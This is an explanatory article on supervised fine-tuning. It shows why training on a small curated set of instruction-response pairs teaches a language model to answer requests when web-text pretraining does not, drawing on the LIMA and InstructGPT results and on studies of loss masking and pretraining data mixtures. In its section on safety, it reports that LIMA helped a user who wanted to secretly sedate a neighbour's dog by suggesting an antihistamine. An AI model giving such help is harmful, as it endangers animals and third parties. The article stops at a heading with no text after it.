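# Why supervised fine-tuning on a small curated dataset teaches instruction following when pretraining on web text does not

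## What do pretraining and supervised fine-tuning each train a model to do?

Developers build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. The first is pretraining, in which they train a neural network with random initial values to predict a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it often fails to answer a plain request and may respond to a question by writing more questions. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Its first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model further on prompts paired with good responses so that it learns to do what users ask. When the pairs cover many kinds of request, practitioners also call this instruction tuning.

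SFT can work with as few as 1,000 varied instruction-response pairs, according to Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. Before SFT, the base model has already trained on trillions of words without learning to answer requests reliably. The mathematics of the two stages is nearly identical, so it cannot alone explain this difference in instruction following.

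### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the remainder over thousands of alternatives. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

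$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A large model has billions of them. Training changes the weights in many small gradient steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted that batch. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

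In pretraining the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually occurred. Averaged over texts *x* from the corpus distribution *p*<sub>D</sub>, it is

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_D}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_D}\left[\sum_t\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Training programs usually average the loss over all tokens. This average is usually called next-token loss or cross-entropy. A token's loss is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 nats if the model gave it probability 0.01.

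Lowering this loss has an exact meaning. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and for the corpus and the model it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_D\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_D}\left[\log\frac{p_D(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]=L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)-H(p_D)$$

The second equality comes from splitting the logarithm of the ratio into two terms, the loss and the entropy of the corpus, *H*(*p*<sub>D</sub>), which measures how unpredictable the text is. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the entropy does not depend on θ, so it has no effect on the gradient. Any reduction in the loss therefore reduces the KL divergence by the same amount, and the divergence reaches zero only when the model's distribution equals that of the corpus.

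Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain request appears many times in the pretraining corpus, followed by another request 90% of the time and by an answer 10% of the time. The best possible model reproduces this split exactly, and its loss is the entropy of the split, 0.325 nats. A model that gives each continuation probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats, and the difference of 0.368 is the KL divergence. A model that answered 99% of the time would be far more useful to a person with a question, but its loss would be about 4.1 nats, because it gives only 1% probability to the continuation that appears 90% of the time.

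KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For the 50/50 model, swapping them changes it from 0.37 to 0.51. Pretraining uses the "forward" order, which averages over the data and heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to anything that appears there. A pretrained model therefore has to keep some probability on every sort of continuation in the corpus, including good answers.

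Pretraining corpora are enormous. The model described in the technical report *Motif 3* (2026) was pretrained on approximately 12.5 trillion tokens of general, technical, multilingual and reasoning text. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) notes that web pages typically make up a large part of such mixtures. However, pretraining data is no longer cleanly separated from fine-tuning data. One of the datasets used for Motif 3 is named Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1.

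### The same loss on different text

For SFT, developers collect *k* pairs of instructions and responses. The loss that Hewitt and colleagues give is the average, over the pairs, of the negative log-probability of each response given its instruction. With *x*<sub>i</sub> for an instruction and *y*<sub>i</sub> for its response, it is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

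Each term is again a sum over tokens, now those of the response, with the instruction and the earlier part of the response as context. Huang and colleagues show that the KL argument also applies here, so minimising this loss minimises the divergence from the dataset's responses to the model's responses, averaged over the instructions. The model is now trained to predict what the people who assembled the dataset put after an instruction, rather than what tends to come next in the corpus.

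Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, treat pretraining as the special case in which the prompt is empty. Their training system multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by a weight. The weight is 1 for corpus tokens in pretraining and for response tokens in supervised fine-tuning, and 0 for prompt tokens in supervised fine-tuning.

The change of target can be measured in OLMo 2, a family of open models. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compares the model's average loss on a text with the entropy of its predictions, which is what the average loss would be if its probabilities were right. After pretraining, the two roughly agreed on the pretraining text. After SFT, they agreed on the fine-tuning text but no longer on the pretraining text, so the model's probabilities no longer accurately described the text that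 most of its training had used.

Developers adjust some settings between the two stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the figures for OLMo 2. The peak learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the weights, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. For the 7-billion-weight version, a pretraining batch held 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens, or about 4 million tokens, while an SFT batch held 256 prompts with their responses. These adjustments make the updates smaller but don't change the loss function.

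### One request in both kinds of training

A web page listing things to ask a kitchen assistant might contain the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" followed by "Give me a recipe for cake". Pretraining scores the model's prediction of every token on the page, given the tokens before it, including the line break and the whole request for cake. The gradient step then makes the whole sequence more probable, including the move from one request to the next. On other pages, the same line might be followed by a real recipe or a forum joke, and training on those pages makes those continuations more probable.

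For SFT, a developer pairs the line with a response that begins "Tiramisu is made by" and puts both into a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who is writing. The formatted text contains, in order, a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end-of-turn token.

| Part of the sequence | In the web page | In the SFT example |
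|---|---|---|
| Markers for user and assistant | Absent | Present, not scored |
| "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" | Scored | Not scored |
| What comes next | The request for cake, scored | The recipe, scored |
| End token | At the end of the document | Directly after the recipe, scored |

Practitioners call giving the instruction zero weight "masking". The loss on a full sequence is the sum of −log *p*(instruction) and −log *p*(response | instruction), and masking drops the first term. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't train the model to predict what users will ask, though each prediction in the response still depends on the instruction. Lambert reports that in conversations with several turns, some developers compute the loss on only the last assistant response and others on all of them, but both groups mask the user's turns.

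Masking prompt tokens is a convention, and instruction tuning can work without it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) puts adjustable weights on prompt and response tokens, where the usual setting is 0 for prompts and 1 for responses. It argues that a model with no training signal from prompts may struggle with unfamiliar ones, and that full weight on responses may lead it to overfit common phrasings. In a controlled comparison on 30,000 synthetic examples, *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports an average score of 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without. The gap is small, it comes from one low-resource setting, and the starting model had already been through instruction tuning, but the result does suggest that masking is not what makes SFT work.

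The template probably matters more, because it ties the new behaviour to a recognisable context. Chan and colleagues observe that developers do not expect the special markers to occur in the pretraining data. In the SFT data, the text after the assistant marker is always meant to be a successful response, whereas web text has no marker that signals this. Even a good textbook may print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake, and training on it can lead a base model to assign some probability to such a wrong answer.

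SFT also uses the end-of-turn token to train the model to stop after answering. A base model generates text until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches the length limit. In its training data, that token comes at the end of documents, which may be pages after the first useful sentence. In SFT data, the end-of-turn token comes immediately after each answer and counts towards the loss like any other token.

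### Continuations beside answers

The difference is easy to see in the models' outputs. The first two comparisons below come from Lambert. The first is an illustration, and the second uses real models. The third comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT model.

| Prompt | Base model | After post-training |
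|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Asks for the capitals of Germany and Italy | Names Paris |
| The president of the united states in 2006 was | Names George W. Bush, then drifts through governors, executive orders and calendar facts | Names Bush, gives the dates of the two terms and stops |
| A request, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog | Writes three more requests for stories | Starts the story, in French |

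In the second row, the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the right answer immediately but then kept generating text. The post-trained models in the second and third rows had training beyond SFT, so these rows show the effect of post-training as a whole.

A small exercise in Lambert's book shows the effect of SFT alone. It fine-tunes a base OLMo 2 model of about a billion weights on No Robots, a dataset of roughly 10,000 human-written examples, and prints the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts every 50 steps. At step 0 the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and finishes with the end token.

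Developers can also get answers from a base model through in-context learning, which means using examples in the prompt to change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. If the prompt contains several questions with their answers and ends with a new question, a base model will often answer it, because an answer is now the most likely continuation.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes after SFT, changes the model's weights. The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model learns only from scores on its own responses, rather than from example responses to imitate, as in SFT.

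### How InstructGPT framed the problem in 2022

The InstructGPT paper contains the best-known account of the contrast between the two objectives. Ouyang and colleagues called the language modelling objective *misaligned* because predicting "the next token on a webpage from the internet" differs from following "the user's instructions helpfully and safely". On this view, a bigger model trained in the same way would predict web pages better but would not necessarily serve its user better. Later systems have far outgrown the paper's underlying model, GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but many later accounts still start from this diagnosis.

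Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained the difference between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting a pattern as if the request were text "on a random webpage". InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

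OpenAI researchers first had about 40 contractors write demonstrations of good responses and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning against that reward model. Contractors rated plain GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt higher, the SFT model higher still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning highest.

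The SFT stage used 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 from contractors and 1,430 from OpenAI's customers. This count overstates the variety, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction by combining it with different sets of worked examples. The demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Multiplying the average lengths by the counts gives about 620,000 tokens of demonstrations, including validation examples. SFT datasets have since grown much larger. The one behind *K2-V2* (2025), an open model, has about 10 billion scored tokens, which is still less than a thousandth of the pretraining corpus of Motif 3.

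Ouyang and colleagues ran SFT for 16 epochs. The model began to overfit after the first epoch, as measured by its loss on held-out demonstrations, but further epochs continued to raise both the reward model's scores and the contractors' ratings. A model can therefore get worse at predicting the exact words of unseen demonstrations while people come to prefer its answers. This complicates the picture of SFT as pure distribution matching, because the training loss is only a proxy for what developers want.

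SFT of the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1/740 of the 3,640 used for pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the whole procedure, including reinforcement learning, used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The company inferred that so little training could add few new abilities, and suggested that it "unlocks" ones GPT-3 already had. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some standard language benchmarks until the researchers mixed pretraining text back in.

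## Why does predicting web text not produce a model that follows instructions?

A request typed into a base model comes with almost no context. On the web, the same words might open a forum thread, sit in a list of writing prompts or appear on a school worksheet, and each of those pages continues differently. The model's prediction averages over the possibilities. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the average out for a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. With *c* for the text so far, *w* for the next token and *f* for the source, it is

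$$P(w\mid c)=\sum_f P(f\mid c)\,P(w\mid c,f)$$

The first factor is the probability that the text comes from source *f*, given the text so far. The second is the probability of the next token if the text does come from *f*. This is the law of total probability, so it holds however documents are sorted into kinds and assumes nothing about the network's internals. Castillo and colleagues use it to explain why a few Reddit-like sentences in a prompt can push a model into a "Reddit mode".

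The same sum applies to a bare instruction if *f* stands for whether the page continues with an answer, another instruction, or a comment on the instruction. Even if the model predicts an excellent answer for pages that continue with one, it will produce that answer with probability no greater than the weight on those pages.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the text after a bare request in some corpus is another request 60% of the time, a comment or other page text 38% of the time, and an answer 2% of the time. A model that predicts this corpus perfectly would answer a bare request only 2% of the time.

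If 2% of such requests in web text are followed by answers, training on more of the same kind of text brings the model's estimate of that share closer to 2%. In a sample of 100 requests, the share with answers would typically differ from 2% by about 1.4 percentage points, and in a sample of 10,000 by about 0.14 points. A model that happened to answer 5% of the time early in training would therefore answer less often as its predictions improved.

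A useful assistant might answer 95% of the time. The change in the odds is

$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.02/0.98}=19\times 49=931,\qquad \log_2 931\approx 9.9\text{ bits}$$

The factor of 931 applies to only one choice, near the start of the response. Once the text contains the first sentence of an answer, most of the weight is already on pages that continue answering, and the model's ordinary predictions can supply the rest.

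Either training or context can provide the factor. By Bayes' rule, a prompt provides it if its wording is 931 times as common before answers as before other continuations. In-context learning, which puts solved questions in the prompt, gets answers from a base model this way. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's first LLaMA models with such prompts on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The largest model, with the same weights throughout, gave an exactly matching answer 23.8% of the time with no examples in the prompt and 39.9% of the time with 64. Some of the gain probably came from the examples showing how short an answer the scoring required, which is also information about what kind of text comes next.

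Without such help, base models do poorly. Hewitt and colleagues had an AI judge compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The base version of Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the comparisons and that of OLMo-7B-Feb2024 won 4.7%. These win rates don't measure the share of prompts answered, so their resemblance to the invented 2% is a coincidence. They also depend on how the answers were generated. Hewitt and colleagues always took the most probable token, and under that rule an answer with a probability of 2% may never appear. A model can therefore score low even if it can distinguish fitting answers from unfitting ones, and both base models usually gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to another instruction.

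### A thousand answers among 1.4 trillion tokens

The web contains plenty of questions with answers. Touvron and colleagues trained their largest model, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, made up 2% of that mixture, or about 28 billion tokens. They sorted the answers on each page by score, with the highest first.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023), the best-known experiment with a small curated set, fine-tuned this model on 1,000 prompts and responses. The set totals about 750,000 tokens, and 400 of the examples are from Stack Exchange. The Stack Exchange text in the pretraining corpus was roughly 37,000 times the size of the entire LIMA set.

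The model had already been trained on questions followed by answers during pretraining, many millions of tokens before it was trained on LIMA's examples. Those examples look less like forum pages because Zhou and colleagues chose questions that made sense on their own and removed links, answers written in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers.

Fine-tuning raises the share of such text. If LIMA were mixed into the pretraining corpus, it would account for one token in every 1.9 million. The 65-billion-weight model was pretrained on about 350,000 batches of 4 million tokens, so each batch would contain about two LIMA tokens if they were spread evenly. The other four million or so would move the weights towards predicting ordinary pages. In fine-tuning, each batch contained only LIMA examples, 32 at a time. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 passes over the data, or about 470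 gradient steps, and every step moved the weights towards predicting the curated responses.

Scattering LIMA's 1,000 answered requests through the invented corpus would achieve little. Suppose the corpus contains a million bare requests, of which 20,000 have answers. Adding LIMA's examples would raise the share of requests that a perfect predictor answers from 2.0% to 2.1%. To reach 95% only by adding examples, a developer would need 18.6 million more answered requests. Fine-tuning avoids this because its objective doesn't include the million original requests.

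They do survive in the weights, however. Dilution explains why the curated examples need their own training stage, but a network with random weights could not learn to write recipes or explain physics from 1,000 examples.

### Is it the loss, the masking or the text?

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss function, so it cannot explain why only fine-tuning teaches instruction following. Masking is a more plausible explanation, because a model might learn to answer requests once training stops rewarding it for predicting them.

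In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens without masking. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA twice, once with the loss on responses only and once with the loss on instructions as well. They evaluated both models on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and on MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades answers to conversational questions.

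| Training | Tokens scored in fine-tuning | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | None | 0.01% | 1.16 |
| Pretraining, then LIMA | Responses | 33.06% | 4.77 |
| Pretraining, then LIMA | Instructions and responses | 32.94% | 4.83 |

The last row is almost identical to the second and does not resemble the first, which suggests that masking is not essential. Fine-tuning with the loss on both the instruction and the response is close to continued pretraining on a tiny and unusual corpus, and it still produces a model that answers.

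One remaining difference is the chat template. Shi and colleagues kept its markers in the text but excluded them from the loss. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the words "user" and "assistant" in their own template with meaningless labels and reached the same conclusions, so the model does not learn to respond from the labels' meaning. A consistent marker between the instruction and the response may still help.

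On other datasets the choice of scored tokens matters more, and scoring the instructions often helps. On one dataset with long instructions and short outputs, Shi and colleagues found that the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 4.42% to 9.78% when the loss covered both. They attribute such gains to reduced overfitting. Models trained to predict the instructions as well as the outputs fitted their training data less closely, predicted new instruction data better and copied less from the training responses.

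*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* tests settings between the two extremes. It fine-tunes five base models on three datasets, using 35 combinations of prompt and response weights, for a total of 525 fine-tuned models. The usual setting never gave the best average score. The best setting beat it by 6.55% in relative terms, but this overstates the gain a developer could expect from fixing the weights in advance, because the best of the 35 was picked after seeing the scores. Giving prompts and responses equal full weight, the closest match to pretraining, scored best in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset.

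In the same experiments, training on the prompts alone, with the responses at zero weight, often improved instruction following over the base model. This conflicts with the simplest version of the mixture argument, which predicts that a model trained on requests will produce more requests. A template might reconcile the two, because the model could learn to expect requests in the user's turn without expecting them in the assistant's. The finding still counts against any account that attributes the improvement entirely to training on scored responses.

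### Pretraining on instructions and answers

If a model's responses depend on its pretraining text, a model pretrained on a different mixture should respond differently from the start. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a version of this by converting ordinary pretraining documents into pairs of instructions and answers and training new models only on these pairs.

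To build the data, they first collected millions of queries that people had put to chatbots, search engines and forums, and turned them into about 18 million templates with blanks for specific details. A retrieval system matched each document with templates that could be filled in and answered from its text. A small language model then filled in the template and extracted an answer. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the document. Another model graded the pairs and discarded the weak ones. For example, the pipeline turned a web page about diabetes and dental disease into a question about the effects of diabetes, with an answer taken from the page.

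Patel and colleagues trained the two kinds of model on the same number of tokens from the same source documents. The table gives their results at 300 billion tokens. MixEval combines questions from many academic benchmarks. The last column is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the FineInstructions model won against the model with standard pretraining.

| Model size (weights) | MixEval, standard pretraining | MixEval, FineInstructions | AlpacaEval wins for FineInstructions |
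|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 18.5% | 31.9% | 65.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 24.0% | 33.0% | 63.6% |
| 7 billion | 33.0% | 42.6% | 59.0% |

The advantage is consistent, but the experiment does not compare a model that answers with one that merely continues the text. Patel and colleagues gave the standard models each question between the words "Instruction:" and "Answer:", read the outputs, and found that all the models responded reasonably well. The template had already made the models more likely to continue the text as a page with an answer would. A test using the requests alone would probably have shown a bigger gap.

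On MixEval, at 1.8 billion weights, accuracy on the TriviaQA portion, which tests recall of facts, rose only from 20.4% to 20.9%. Accuracy on the DROP portion, which asks about a supplied passage, rose from 13.6% to 38.0%. This suggests that the gain came more from better use of the question than from better storage of facts, although TriviaQA accuracy also improved considerably in a smaller experiment with 23 billion tokens.

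Questions and answers in the corpus are not enough by themselves. Patel and colleagues also trained a model on documents with generated questions and answers, many of which made sense only alongside the source document. The FineInstructions model won 76.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons against that model, a larger margin than against standard pretraining, so realistic, self-contained requests seem to matter. The changed format probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the pipeline's filtering and the instruction-tuned Llama model that produced training examples for the smaller models probably contributed too.

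Patel and colleagues concede that ordinary pretraining would probably do better than their method on perplexity, a standard measure derived from next-token loss. They did not report perplexity themselves. The mixture argument implies the same result, because training only on answered requests does not teach a model to match the proportions of different kinds of text on the web.

### Labelling web text instead of replacing it

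A developer can also keep the mixture unchanged and label each passage with the part it belongs to. In the invented corpus, a tag before every answered request would let the model learn that tagged requests are nearly always answered and untagged ones almost never are. The corpus would still contain 2% answers, but a user who wanted one would add the tag, so the sum would no longer include the guess about *f*.

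Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this with undesirable text. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the corpus, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" token before each one according to its score. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens, then generated text after the "good" token. The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after standard pretraining. The tagged model did about as well as the standard one on ordinary language tasks but worse at writing code.

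Tagging text throughout training also worked better than standard pretraining followed by fine-tuning on tagged text. On a measure of how much personal information the models produced, the fully tagged model scored 0.0013, while a model that switched to tags for the second half of training scored 0.0018. These results count against the idea that a short final stage can fix anything. But instruction tuning may be a much easier task, because it takes a continuation that the model already assigns some probability and makes it the usual one, whereas Korbak and colleagues were trying to make a rare output even rarer.

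Later systems use richer labels. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a special token scattered through unsafe passages and a search method that steers generation away from text likely to contain it. Castillo and colleagues replaced the two tags with 844 features of meaning, which a separate part of the network reads. They also derived how far such a signal can lower the loss. Without the signal, the lowest possible loss on the next stretch of text is that text's entropy given the context. With it, the minimum falls by the amount of information the signal adds about the text beyond the context. The model therefore learns to rely on the signal only where the context leaves real doubt, and a bare request leaves a great deal of doubt about what comes next.

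None of this work removed the need for fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues did not test instruction following, and Castillo and colleagues still fine-tuned their model on a mixture of 396 million tokens and a further 140 million tokens of synthetic conversations.

### Instruction data in recent base models

The contrast between web text and curated answers was sharper in 2023 than it is now. Many developers have since added instruction data to pretraining, often in a late phase called midtraining, which uses a smaller and better mixture of data.

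*OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the midtraining sources of OLMo 2, which include 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Its successor is documented in more detail. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens with these parts among others:

| Type of text | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|
| Instruction data (FLAN and the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set) | 6.1% |
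| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Written-out reasoning | 8.3% |
| General web pages from Common Crawl | 22.5% |

The stated purpose of the instruction data is to "prime models for instruction-tuning". Midtraining also partly prevents dilution, since the same data would make up only about 0.1% of the text if it were spread over the roughly 6 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining. The Tülu 3 portion alone has 1.1 billion tokens, nearly 1,500 times as many as LIMA. The developers removed the chat markers and separated the messages with blank lines, so the base model is trained on conversations without the template that fine-tuning later uses.

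Even the web pages in Olmo 3's training data were filtered in a way that favored pages resembling answers. Its developers used a quality classifier, and the examples of good text they trained the classifier on included chatbot conversations and simple explanations written for Reddit users.

NVIDIA does something similar on a larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) both report pretraining partly on synthetic data in the style of fine-tuning sets, covering code, science and general topics. Other developers reuse NVIDIA's public dataset of this kind. *EngGPT2* (2026) includes it to improve instruction following and reasoning. The dataset supplies 6.8% of the tokens in the mixture for *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Counting repeated passes, that is nearly 1.6 trillion tokens, more than the entire corpus of the first LLaMA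 models.

These disclosures complicate any comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version. If a recent base model answers a bare request, that may be because its developers raised the share of answers in its training text. If fine-tuning on 1,000 examples then makes it a good assistant, that may be partly because it had already seen millions of instruction examples. Models without published training data may also have been trained on chatbot output that nobody chose to include. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) makes this point about the Llama and Mistral base models and treats an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as relatively "clean".

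Pretraining data may contain instruction data, so Hewitt and colleagues ran their experiments on two models. They could not rule out deliberately added instruction data in Llama-2-7B, but the developers of OLMo-7B-Feb2024 had said they did not intentionally include any. Both base models lost almost every comparison with their instruction-tuned versions, and both improved greatly after fine-tuning on LIMA's roughly 1,000 examples. Instruction data in pretraining may make the effect of a small dataset look larger than it is, but the OLMo result indicates that the effect does not depend on such data.

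## How well does fine-tuning on a thousand examples work, and which examples matter?

OpenAI researchers had already changed GPT-3's behaviour with far fewer examples than InstructGPT would use. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion weights on 80 questions, each with an answer of 40 to 340 words. They wanted the model's answers on sensitive topics to follow written positions, such as opposing violence and treating beauty as subjective. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects like history and science, and the other ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly. One of the researchers first wrote the examples herself, but the model's output was no better than her drafts, and they then hired a professional writer.

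The largest model trained for 40 gradient steps. Solaiman and Dennison tested it on 40 new questions, 34 of which had no close match in the training set, and human raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted the positions. The average rose from 2.38 to 3.58 for political questions and from 3.04 to 4.23 for relationships, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism. The gains were largest in the largest models. A control model, fine-tuned on 100 passages of well-written prose with no particular stance, scored between the base model and the targeted one on toxicity, so good writing alone explains only part of the effect. The largest model scored within one percentage point of its base version on 12 of 18 capability tests.

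In a side experiment more directly relevant to instruction following, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight model on growing numbers of examples. They checked its punctuation, whether it answered the question, and whether its answers were as long as those in the training set. All three mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. The prompts used a question-and-answer format, which already makes a base model more likely to answer, so bare requests may need more examples.

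### The LIMA experiment

LIMA tested whether a small set could produce a general assistant. The first step was to collect varied prompts with responses in a single consistent style. Zhou and colleagues drew their 1,000 examples from these sources:

| Source | Examples | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
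| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The researchers took only top answers from Stack Exchange, with a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. For wikiHow, they used the article's title as the prompt and its text as the response. Popular Reddit replies are often jokes, so the researchers picked stories and poems from the site by hand. In many of the answers they wrote themselves, they acknowledged the question before answering it, because early experiments suggested that this consistent format helped.

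Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs but could not use the loss to decide when to stop. Perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples got worse as training went on, which usually indicates overfitting. Over the same steps, ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers improved. Ouyang and colleagues had seen the same conflict with InstructGPT. Zhou and colleagues therefore used 50 held-out prompts to choose checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, or roughly 160 to 310 gradient steps.

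Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 test prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or saw no significant difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The other models' responses all date from April 2023, so the results don't show how a model like LIMA would compare with a current assistant.

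A fifth comparison is the most useful for judging the data because both models started from the same LLaMA weights. The researchers fine-tuned the other model on Alpaca, 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Crowd workers preferred LIMA's responses 53% of the time and the Alpaca model's 26% of the time, although LIMA had trained on about a fiftieth as many examples.

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, so 88% met the request. Seven of the 50 prompts had no training example in a related format. The researchers added 13 more prompts of that kind, and of the 20 answers, nine were excellent, seven were acceptable and four failed. The sample is small, but it shows no sharp drop in quality on unfamiliar formats.

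### The superficial alignment hypothesis

To explain these results, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

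LIMA's success supports the claim that a small set of examples is enough for the kinds of request in the test. It only indirectly supports the claim that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, since 750,000 tokens of fine-tuning data seem too few to teach a model about cooking, physics and history.

### Variety, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model to find out which features of the data mattered. They used at least 2,000 examples because training this smaller model on 1,000 was less stable. They generated five responses to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 6.

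To test whether variety in the prompts matters, LIMA compared training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. However, the two sources also differ in length. In LIMA's main training set, wikiHow responses average over three times the length of Stack Exchange ones, and the training program cut texts off at 2,048 tokens, so some of the wikiHow articles may have lost their endings.

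The test of quality is better controlled, since both sets of examples came from Stack Exchange. Filtering for score, length and style raised the average grade by 0.5 points, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of better answers from that of a more uniform style.

To test the effect of quantity, the researchers trained on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the size of the smallest, but the grades did not improve. All the extra examples came from the same source, so the result shows diminishing returns only for more data of one kind. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness, so it might have missed gains in factual accuracy or mathematics.

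Small additions to LIMA's data had much larger effects when they covered something missing. The original 1,000 examples contained no conversations with more than one exchange. In ten live conversations, LIMA referred back to earlier turns surprisingly well, but in six of them it had failed to follow a prompt by the third exchange. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and fine-tuned the base model again, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In another experiment, adding as few as six examples enabled the model to produce text with a complex structure.

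Safety improved less completely. LIMA's training data included 13 toxic or malicious prompts with full or partial refusals. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 18 of the 20 without malicious intent and 6 of the 10 with it. It tended to fail when the malicious intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and began giving guidelines for its use.

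### Criticism of LIMA, and the replies

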